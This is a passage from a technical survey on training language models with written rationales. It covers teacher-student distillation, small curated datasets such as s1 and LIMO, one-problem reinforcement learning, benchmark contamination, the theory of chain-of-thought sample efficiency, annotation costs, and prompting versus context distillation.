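The ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' results, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. That figure may somewhat overstate the relationship, since it fell to 0.70 when the researchers capped ranks at 50 instead of 100. Using the ratio to choose one of 33 traces for each problem raised every student's score by 6 to 9 points over random choice. Compared with the best single teacher for each student, the gain was at most 1.2 points, and one student did slightly worse. The method is therefore mainly useful for finding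 a suitable teacher without training the student on each one's traces. It has so far been tried only on mathematics traces, and it can't help if none of the candidates suits the student.

Zhu and colleagues start from the student's mistakes. They sample several of the student's solutions to each problem and check whether it keeps giving the same wrong answer, gives different wrong answers, or fails only occasionally. They then give the teacher one failed attempt and a prompt suited to that pattern, and the teacher writes several corrections. Of the correct ones, they keep the one whose first eight sentences after the error are most probable for the student. Choosing the most familiar text need not conflict with Yang and colleagues' results, because every candidate already corrects something the student got wrong. The method gave the best average on five mathematics tests for both students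 they tried.

Luo and colleagues rewrite the traces instead. R1 was trained to solve problems rather than to teach, and its traces include approaches it abandons. In a preliminary test, students trained on 10,000 traces without abandoned steps generally did better and wrote shorter answers than students trained on 10,000 traces with them. Problems that R1 solves without a false start may also be easier, which could account for part of the difference. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite traces. The model is rewarded for text that the student can predict well, but gets no reward if an abandoned step remains. Students trained on the rewritten traces did better than those trained on the originals, particularly on tasks unlike the training problems.

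This seems to contradict Li, Cao and colleagues, who argue that student models need training examples that include dead ends and recoveries. But they deleted steps at random, which left gaps in the argument, while the rewriting model removes the detours and keeps the argument connected. Their student was also much larger than the models Luo and colleagues are concerned with, which typically have fewer than 10 billion parameters. A method in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) avoids much of the mismatch by repairing the student's own reasoning using supplied evidence, then training on the result.

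### What else the student inherits

Students copy their teachers' style as well as useful methods. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranks changed most in training were largely stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, studied this word by word in a method where the teacher scores the student's own attempts. Some of the teacher's corrections only replaced "4" with "four" or "so" with "therefore". To find which corrections were useful, the researchers sampled many continuations from each point and measured how often each next word led to a right answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement between the teachers' guidance and this measure was at most 0.06, and the guidance was more helpful on failed attempts than on successful ones.

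Flawed rationales can also pass a filter that checks only the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that answer-conditioned rationales were also harmful, on average, when one model wrote them and a smaller one trained on them, although every rationale ended in the correct answer. Hsieh and colleagues warn that students inherit the teacher's social biases, which an answer filter doesn't check for either.

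A student model may partly inherit its teacher's weaknesses outside the training subject. QwQ-32B-Preview scores 19.1% on grade-school mathematics in several languages, and training on 17,000 of its traces lowered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 42.3% to 33.0%. Training on R1's traces lowered it almost as much, so some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning itself. The student kept most of its ability to follow instructions, scoring 75.8% compared with QwQ's 42.5%.

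Researchers who use another developer's model as the teacher also need that developer to share the model's full reasoning traces, rather than only its answers or a summary of its reasoning. Someone also has to train the teacher first. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

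## How many annotated explanations each method needs

STaR starts from about ten written rationales, but on CommonsenseQA it also needs 9,741 questions with correct answers, and the model has to generate at least one rationale for each question in every round. The resources a method needs therefore include written rationales, questions, checked answers, and the computation for sampling text from a model. Methods that need fewer written rationales usually need more of at least one of the others.

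Several results from 2025 seem to need almost no data. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) trained a strong reasoning model on 1,000 rationales, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used 817. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) used a single problem and no rationales.

| Method | Rationales | Checked answers | Questions | Sampling |
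|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | One per training pair and three per test or validation pair, by people | About 570,000 labels | About 570,000 pairs | None |
| CoS-E, five-choice version | 10,962, by people | 10,962 | 10,962 | None |
| GSM8K solutions, training set | 7,473, by people | 7,473 | 7,473 | None |
| STaR on CommonsenseQA | About 10, by people | 9,741 | 9,741 | One or two attempts per question per round |
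| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models | 804,745 examples, by models | For about 600,000 reasoning examples | Hundreds of thousands | Several solutions per reasoning problem |
| s1 | 1,000, kept from about 59,000 by a model | Used to judge difficulty | 59,029 | One rationale and two test attempts per question |
| LIMO | 817, by people and models | Used to filter problems and solutions | Tens of millions | Repeated attempts by several models |
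| DeepSeek-R1's starting set | Thousands | Needed for the reinforcement learning that follows | Thousands | Reinforcement learning follows |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None | One per question, or a set of tests | At most 332,800 | Over 5 million solutions |
| One-problem reinforcement learning | None | 1 | 1, chosen from 1,209 | About 2 million solutions |

The R1-Zero figure of 332,800 is 10,400 steps multiplied by 32 questions per step, assuming no question was repeated. The table also leaves out the work of correcting bad explanations in human collections. Camburu and colleagues had 11% of their explanations rewritten because they followed an uninformative template.

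### Choosing a thousand rationales

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a rationale for each. They removed badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long rationales. The final 1,000 questions cover 50 subjects, and 384 come from sources the researchers already trusted.

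They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set and on several alternatives:

| Training set | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Selection beat random choice by 13 points on AIME, a difference of only four problems. On the other two tests, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the random thousand produced most of the gain on MATH-500. AIME scores are also hard to compare between research groups. Ye and colleagues measured 16.5% for the same untrained model, three problems fewer than the figure in the table.

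Training on the 1,000 selected examples took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for the full set. But the selection used the length of each rationale, so Gemini had to write all 59,000 rationales first, and the method does not save much annotation.

Only 53.6% of the selected rationales reach the correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process. Their result agrees with Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that traces with wrong answers are nearly as useful as traces with correct answers.

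Training on more examples can still give better results. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 63.3% on AIME, and DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on about 800,000, scored 72.6%. These models learned from different teachers, so the number of examples may not be the only cause of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match the larger set. They raised their own model's score to 56.7% without more training by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning.

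### Choosing 817

Ye and colleagues' 817 examples took far more work to produce than their number suggests. The team started with tens of millions of problems. They dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within a few attempts, then kept only problems that much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed to solve. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models. The team studied the correct solutions together to decide what made a solution good, then used rules and a language model to pick the best one for each problem.

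Training on LIMO's examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. The same original model reached 50.2% on AIME after training on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, a public collection of R1's solutions, but dropped from 16.5% to 6.5% after training on 100,000 examples from another collection, NuminaMath. Both collections differ from LIMO in their sources as well as their size, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of careful selection.

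In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew three random sets of 500 problems, one from the easier levels of MATH, one from the harder levels, and one from past AIME papers, and had DeepSeek-R1 solve them all. The model trained on the AIME set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on the easiest set. Difficulty clearly mattered, though the AIME training problems also resembled the test. But the model trained on random AIME problems scored within two test problems of the one trained on the full LIMO set, which suggests that most of the elaborate filtering was unnecessary given a suitable source of problems.

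Solution quality made a similar difference. Ye and colleagues graded solutions to the same 500 problems on five levels of quality. Solutions at the top level had clear, well-explained steps and thorough checking. A model trained on them scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on solutions from the bottom level.

### What the model already knows

The choice of starting model mattered more than either. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same number of parameters, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% and 94.8%. Qwen2.5 already scored 16.5% on AIME before this training. The main difference between the two models is that Qwen2.5 had much better mathematics and code in its pre-training data.

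Both groups conclude that the ability to reason is already present after pre-training and that a few examples activate it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reads the s1 result the same way. This conclusion fits Li, Cao and colleagues' experiments, in which Llama-3.1-8B gained very little on hard problems from 17,000 traces. It also means that small training sets depend on the large supply of worked solutions in the pre-training data, many written by people, which a count such as 817 examples leaves out.

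### Reinforcement learning with one problem

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without rationales, using GRPO on one problem that the model attempted 1,024 times per step. With the best problem they found, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

Another problem that worked nearly as well asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The model could already do almost all of it, and the official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong (12.7 is closer). Within 100 training steps, the model solved the problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. By the end, it wrote unintelligible text in several languages around the correct working for this problem, while its solutions to test problems remained normal.

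To rank the problems, the researchers had first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps, which used another half a million samples. But the ranking was not essential, since training on almost any one of them raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points. The exceptions were problems for which the model hardly ever earned a reward.

The benefit of more problems depended on the model. These are averages over the six benchmarks, with the wind problem as the single one:

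| Model | Before training (%) | 1 problem (%) | 4 problems (%) | 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

The two models specialized in mathematics gained almost as much from one problem as from the full set. The general Qwen model and the distilled model gained clearly more from the full set, and Llama gained little from either.

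Much of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a result. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for giving any answer that the checking program could read, right or wrong. This format reward raised the model's MATH-500 score by about 29 points and its average score by about 11. Rewarding the correct answer to the wind problem added another 7.4 and 5.8 points, respectively. The format reward worked about equally well with one problem and with 1,209, which helps explain why one problem could replace so many.

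In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one and better than larger datasets.

### Random rewards and remembered problems

If one answer is enough, its correctness may hardly matter. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

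Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

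But memorization can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the shortened problems from Minerva, yet training on the wind problem raised its best Minerva score from 11.0% to 32.7%. Better formatting may account for much of that gain.

*Checking the Checkers* lists two other explanations. One is that GRPO's limit on large changes tends to strengthen whatever the model already does, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. The other is that a strong model can improve under almost any training signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were not in Qwen's data. It still treats the effect of random rewards as real, and attributes it mainly to changes in how varied the model's output is. But Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test problems, so using clean training problems doesn't answer it.

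*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure what a starting model can do. In one experiment, the researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. The prompt can thus bring out useful behaviour that even random updates sometimes strengthen. A result from one model family on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how many annotated examples another model would need.

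### Why visible steps reduce the number of examples

Learning theory gives a separate reason to expect savings from rationales. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) consider a fixed rule that reads a text and adds one token, either 0 or 1. Applying the rule $T$ times to a question produces the answer. The learner knows a class of possible rules and has to find one that gives the right answers. The paper measures the size of the class by its VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s.

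To keep the error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have this many examples, up to a constant factor:

$$\text{answers only:}\quad \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(T\,D\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

$$\text{steps visible:}\quad \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(D\,\log T\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

With $D=100$ and $T=1{,}000$, the leading factor is 100,000 for answers only and about 690 with visible steps. Visible steps lower it because every step applies the same rule, so one chain of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 examples of that rule. For some classes, the larger number is unavoidable when training on answers only, because with fewer than $TD/2$ answers any learner will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) removes the factor of $\log T$ when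 the steps are visible.

The saving isn't guaranteed. If the class of rules is finite, Joshi and colleagues' bound is the same with or without visible steps. But the steps can still make the right rule much easier to find, as they did in Ling and colleagues' search for programs.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a particular kind of rationale helps. Suppose that a flawed method gives wrong answers to 1% of questions, but its written steps differ from the correct ones on 50%. A learner who sees only answers needs about a hundred examples to notice the flaw, while one who sees the steps needs about two. In general, the number of examples falls from roughly $d/\varepsilon$ to $d/I$. Here $d$ is the complexity of the class, and $I$ is the information in the steps:

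$$I=\min_{h}\;-\log \Pr\big[\,h \text{ gives the same steps and answer as the correct method}\,\big],$$

where the minimum covers every method $h$ that answers wrongly more often than $\varepsilon$. In the example, $I=-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$, about 70 times the error rate of 0.01. If the flawed method's steps look right whenever its answers do, $I$ is close to $\varepsilon$ and the rationales save almost nothing. That may be part of the reason why explanations of simple labels helped so little.

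These theorems assume that the visible steps are correct and that the learner starts untrained. They support the view that one rationale can teach a model as much as many answers, but they don't predict that 1,000 rationales, nearly half of them with wrong answers, will be enough for a pre-trained model.

### A cost example

Suppose a team has 10,000 word problems without answers. It can pay people to write a rationale for every problem, or it can write ten rationales and use STaR. The assumed prices are $2 per written rationale, $0.50 per checked answer, $0.50 per million tokens the model writes, and $0.10 per million tokens it reads.

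Zelikman and colleagues needed 36 rounds of STaR on GSM8K without hints. With 10,000 problems and two attempts per problem in each round, that many rounds would take 720,000 attempts. If each attempt uses 1,000 tokens of worked examples as input and produces 200 tokens of output, the total is 720 million input tokens and 144 million output tokens.

| Cost | Human rationales | Ten rationales and sampling |
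|---|---|---|
| Rationales | $20,000 | $20 |
| Checked answers | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Sampling | – | $144 |
| Total | $25,000 | $5,164 |

Annotation for STaR costs about a fifth as much here, and almost all of that is for answers. If the problems already come with answers, it costs less than a hundredth as much. The table leaves out the computation for training, and STaR retrains the model in every round. The two datasets are also not equally useful, since training on human solutions gave much better results on GSM8K than STaR did, although with a different model.

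Sampling is cheap only when rationales are short and the model is small. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per solution and a price of $2 per million tokens for this much larger model, sampling alone would cost about $53,000, more than twice the cost of the 10,000 human rationales.

### When a few annotations are enough

A few annotated rationales are enough when the model can already solve some of the problems and a program can check the answers. Most of the striking results come from recent Qwen models on competition mathematics, where both conditions hold. A model that almost never succeeds needs many more demonstrations first, as Sinha's small GPT-2 did.

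The answers must also be hard to guess, or someone has to judge the reasoning. Open-ended tasks, such as Cohen and Hope's technical problems, have no single correct answer, so the training signal must come from written explanations or from a judge, which may be a model.

Subjects that pre-training barely covered are even harder, because the examples have to teach the model the knowledge as well as how to use it. A team working on a new subject would do better to test the starting model on a few hundred questions, with several attempts at each, before deciding how many rationales to buy.

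## How training differs from guidance in the prompt

A team with ten good rationales can include them in the prompt with each question instead of training the model on them. Training on them affects every later answer, including answers to questions unrelated to the rationales.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number, because it is continuing the list. Fine-tuning on the list instead makes such lists more likely in general, so the fine-tuned model doesn't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it continues the pattern if the text begins a similar list.

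Most of the practical differences follow from this:

| | Guidance in the prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationales | Often about ten | From about ten (STaR) to thousands |
| Cost per query | Every token of the guidance | Nothing extra for the guidance |
| How many explanations fit | As many as the model can read at once | No fixed limit |
| Correcting a mistake | Edit the text | Train again, then test |
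| Effect on other tasks | None once the prompt is gone | Possible, and lasting |
| Who can do it | Anyone who can send a query | Anyone with access to the weights or to a provider's training service |

### Worked examples in the prompt

In 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote eight word problems with chains of thought and used the same eight as prompt examples for four sets of problems. With this prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored higher on GSM8K than a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier, though PaLM was about three times as large.

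The method helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with plain question-and-answer examples. The gains were largest on hard problems and tiny or negative on one-step problems.

Wei and colleagues tested whether written steps help only because they let the model do more computation. They had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K. The style of the examples mattered less. Chains of thought by three different writers all beat the plain prompt by a large margin, as did examples taken from GSM8K itself.

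Explanations can also follow the example answers. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this on 40 varied tasks in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* and found that it helped only large models. The explanations worked better than control text, such as the same explanations with their words scrambled, so the extra length didn't cause the improvement. By contrast, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning after the answer didn't help on GSM8K. But an explanation of an example still comes before the new question, so it can help when the model needs a principle rather than intermediate results.

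Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, found smaller and less regular gains on questions about a given text. One of their tasks lists invented facts, such as who hangs out with whom and who is a student, then asks who hangs out with a student. Another uses a difficult version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and the third is e-SNLI. These are the accuracies, in percent, of two OpenAI models:

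| Model and examples in the prompt | Invented facts | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, answers only | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| InstructGPT, explanation then answer | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| InstructGPT, answer then explanation | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002, answers only | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002, explanation then answer | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| text-davinci-002, answer then explanation | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

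OPT and GPT-3 also gained little accuracy or lost some. Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three tasks, and OpenAI had not published what made it different.

The explanations were often false. On the invented facts, where a good explanation only has to repeat two sentences from the prompt, 27% of the explanations InstructGPT wrote before its answers got the facts wrong. False explanations usually came with wrong answers, so Ye and Durrett could judge which answers to trust by looking for signs that the explanation was false.

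They suspected that chain-of-thought prompting had done so well elsewhere because the tasks resembled running a program. Later evidence supports them. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. The paper reports almost no difference between answering directly and reasoning first on MMLU's exam questions, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

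### Models that already write out their steps

Developers have since trained models on so much step-by-step reasoning that many write it without examples in the prompt. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. One of them, Mathstral, is specialized in mathematics, and the other two are general models. Each row with examples reports the best result from several formats and numbers of examples.

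| Prompt | Mathstral-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| With examples written by people | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| With examples the model wrote itself | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with the human examples. Its own examples lowered the score much less, which suggests that the problem is having to imitate someone else's style and format. Llama sometimes gives an answer before any reasoning, so it still needed a prompt to reason first, but one sentence worked about as well as human examples.

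Examples can still teach a model how to lay out its answer. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), this is now their main function for strong models. In Pushkin and colleagues' results, for example, a program that looked for GSM8K's answer marker credited Qwen with only 3.0% of the problems after one human example. The score was 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final number separately.

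Asking for reasoning also adds little in models trained to reason at length, since training now largely does what chain-of-thought prompts did in 2022. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each GPQA-Diamond question 25 times, telling the model either to answer directly or to think step by step. Asking for step-by-step thinking raised accuracy by about 3% in OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered it by about 3% in Gemini Flash 2.5, while responses took 20% to 80% longer.

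### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A prompt can also supply facts that the model has never seen, and here it has an advantage over training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one dataset, a fictional celebrity's name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." To test the model, they gave it the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as targets in training.

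The training loss helps explain the failure. Minimizing it raises the probability of the description after the name, but doesn't directly raise the probability of the name after the description. When the name and description are both in the prompt, a model can use them in either direction.

The prompt also did better on syllogisms and, by a smaller margin, on comparisons between invented things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). In a larger dataset of 110 linked categories, fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals, probably because other facts in the training text supported the same conclusion. Neither method did well when the training text gave only one fact about a category.

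Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two. They put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the data, and added these to the fine-tuning set. A model trained on the larger set did nearly as well on the celebrities as a model with the data in its prompt, and better in many of the other tests. As in STaR, the model writes text with help in its prompt and then learns to do without that help. The extra text contains no new information, but it states conclusions explicitly, so the model can be trained on them directly.

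In a preliminary experiment, the model learned from eight training examples how to apply an invented procedure for rewriting formulas. Naming the type of formula in a line before each answer improved the result, but putting the same line after the answer did not. Wadhwa and colleagues found the opposite for small models on commonsense questions, so the best position seems to depend on the task.

The evidence comes from one family of models, tested mostly on nonsense words. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Long prompts also caused problems, and for the largest datasets the researchers included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt.

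### Training a model to act as if the prompt were present

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Askell and colleagues introduced the term for a prompt of 14 model conversations, about 4,600 words long. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large general corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\;\|\;p_\theta(X)\big).$$

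The trained model learns to match the probabilities that the prompted model gives to text other than the conversations in the prompt, rather than to recite those conversations, as it might if it were fine-tuned on them. On many tests it did about as well as the prompted model, although crowd workers slightly preferred the prompted one, choosing it in 53% of comparisons.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general training method. The teacher receives a full prompt $T(x)$ for question $x$, the student receives a shorter one $S(x)$, and a function $f$ selects the part of the teacher's output $y$ that the student should learn:

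$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid T(x))}\big[\log p_\theta\big(f(y)\mid S(x)\big)\big]$$

If $f$ removes the reasoning, the student learns to answer directly. Nobody has to label the questions, since the teacher supplies the answers.

To test explanations, the researchers gave the teacher and student the same prompt, except that only the teacher's included reasons why the example answers were right or wrong. Across ten tasks, the student's gain from training correlated at 0.75 with the teacher's gain from the explanations. So distillation passed on the benefit of explanations mainly on tasks where they had helped the teacher.

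Distillation also made better use of a few examples than ordinary fine-tuning. The task was to translate questions into SQL, a database language, with eight worked examples for each database. A model with the examples in its prompt got 28.2% of new questions right, a model distilled from it got 27.9%, and one fine-tuned directly on the eight examples got 18.9%. The distilled model had more training data because its teacher also answered new questions.

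In another experiment, a small student model learned eight-digit addition from a teacher model that wrote out its working. The student saw only the answers, and its accuracy without working rose from 0% to 95%. Two other training methods, which used the same amount of data but included the working, gave 72% and 61%. Nye and colleagues had found no benefit when they trained models to add with a scratchpad and then without one, so the method of transfer matters.

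### Distillation from the student's own answers

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) distinguishes off-policy context distillation, in which the prompted teacher writes the training text, from an on-policy form. The on-policy form works like OPSD, except that the teacher's privileged information is general advice instead of one problem's solution, so the teacher can't copy the answer from its prompt.

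*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms with the prompt itself. For mathematics and two puzzle games, the advice in the prompt was a set of lessons that a model had written after its own attempts, such as a rule about the sum of a number's digits. For medical questions, it was a set of instructions.

| Task and model | No advice (%) | Advice in the prompt (%) | Off-policy (%) | On-policy (%) |
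|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake game, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban game, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |

The reported lead of the trained models over prompting probably overstates the benefit of training. The models were trained on extra problems, and for mathematics and the games the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best test score.

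Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.1% to 70.5% when its prompt included complete solutions to earlier problems, but rose to 77.4% when the prompt instead included general lessons drawn from such solutions. Lessons from Qwen3-8B could lower the accuracy of smaller models when placed in their prompts, but helped when the smaller models learned them through distillation.

A distilled model may do worse if someone puts the prompt back. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found this in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. The distillation loss controls only what the model does without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. They added a second loss that keeps the model's behaviour with the prompt close to its behaviour without it. In 12 of the 14 combinations, this reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was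 restored. The average reduction was 7.2 points.

### What a million queries cost

Ten worked examples of 150 tokens each add 1,500 tokens to every query, or 1.5 billion tokens over a million queries. Providers can reduce the cost of these tokens by caching, which means storing the model's processing of text that stays the same between queries. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one fortieth of the normal price of $8.

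| | Cost of the examples over a million queries |
|---|---|
| No caching | $12,000 |
| Every query reads from the cache | $300 |

This assumes that the cache accepts a text this short. Storing the examples costs 1.25 times the normal price, about 1.5 cents each time. Even storing them again every five minutes for a month would add only about $130.

With caching, lower cost per query is a weak reason to train in most cases. The 10,000 human rationales in the earlier example cost $20,000. If training on them made the examples in the prompt unnecessary, the savings would cover that cost after about 1.7 million queries without caching, but only after about 67 million with it. The case for training is stronger when the guidance is very long or changes with every question, as in a system that retrieves different explanations each time and so can't reuse them from the cache.

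Caching doesn't reduce the cost of the text the model writes. A 200-token chain of thought adds 200 million output tokens over a million queries, whether prompting or training produced it. To avoid those tokens, the model has to learn to answer directly, as Snell and colleagues' student model did for addition.

### Limits, corrections and access

Prompt length used to tightly limit the number of examples a model could be shown. Ye and Durrett could fit only 6 of their HotpotQA examples into a prompt, and 32 from e-SNLI. Current models can read far more, though Lampinen and colleagues' experience with long prompts suggests that not all of it helps. Distillation can get past the limit by showing the teacher a different selection of examples each time. In one test on databases with long descriptions, Snell and colleagues' model had room for four examples but learned from eight, and its accuracy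 rose from 14.2% to 16.2%.

Correcting a trained model takes more care than editing a prompt. Snell and colleagues taught a model to associate four tasks with four numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. The model did the right task 68% of the time when given the new number, but it also did that task 61% of the time when given a wrong number. It had learned to recognize the task from the type of text rather than from the number. Mixing the types of text in training reduced the 61% figure to 16%.

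Training can also affect unrelated abilities. After Qwen3-1.7B learned the Frozen Lake advice, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.3% to 65.4% with off-policy distillation and to 66.7% with on-policy distillation. A prompt can have side effects too, but they last only while the prompt is in use. For example, Askell and colleagues' prompt of 14 conversations lowered small models' scores on programming problems and raised the scores of the two largest models.

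Access to training is narrowing for some commercial models. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model also shuts down when its base model does. Developers can move a prompt to the replacement model the same day, though they need to test it there. Models with downloadable weights avoid both problems for anyone with the hardware to train them.

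### Choosing between them

Sending the model the question alone is a sensible first step. If a recent reasoning model does well, adding worked examples may only lower its accuracy, and a short instruction about the format is often enough. If the model does badly because it lacks facts or local rules, those belong in the prompt, especially if they change often or the model has to combine them in new ways.

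Training makes more sense than prompting when the model can't do the task even with good guidance, or when it is too small to make use of a prompt. It also suits material that is stable and too large to fit in a prompt. If that material consists of facts, the training text should include reversals and other consequences as well as the original statements.

When a prompt works but is too long, context distillation is usually a better choice than fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. The team should then test the new model with and without the old prompt, in case users put it back. The team should also keep the prompt and the practice questions, because it will need them again when the base model is retired.

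## Whether a trained rationale gives the real reasons

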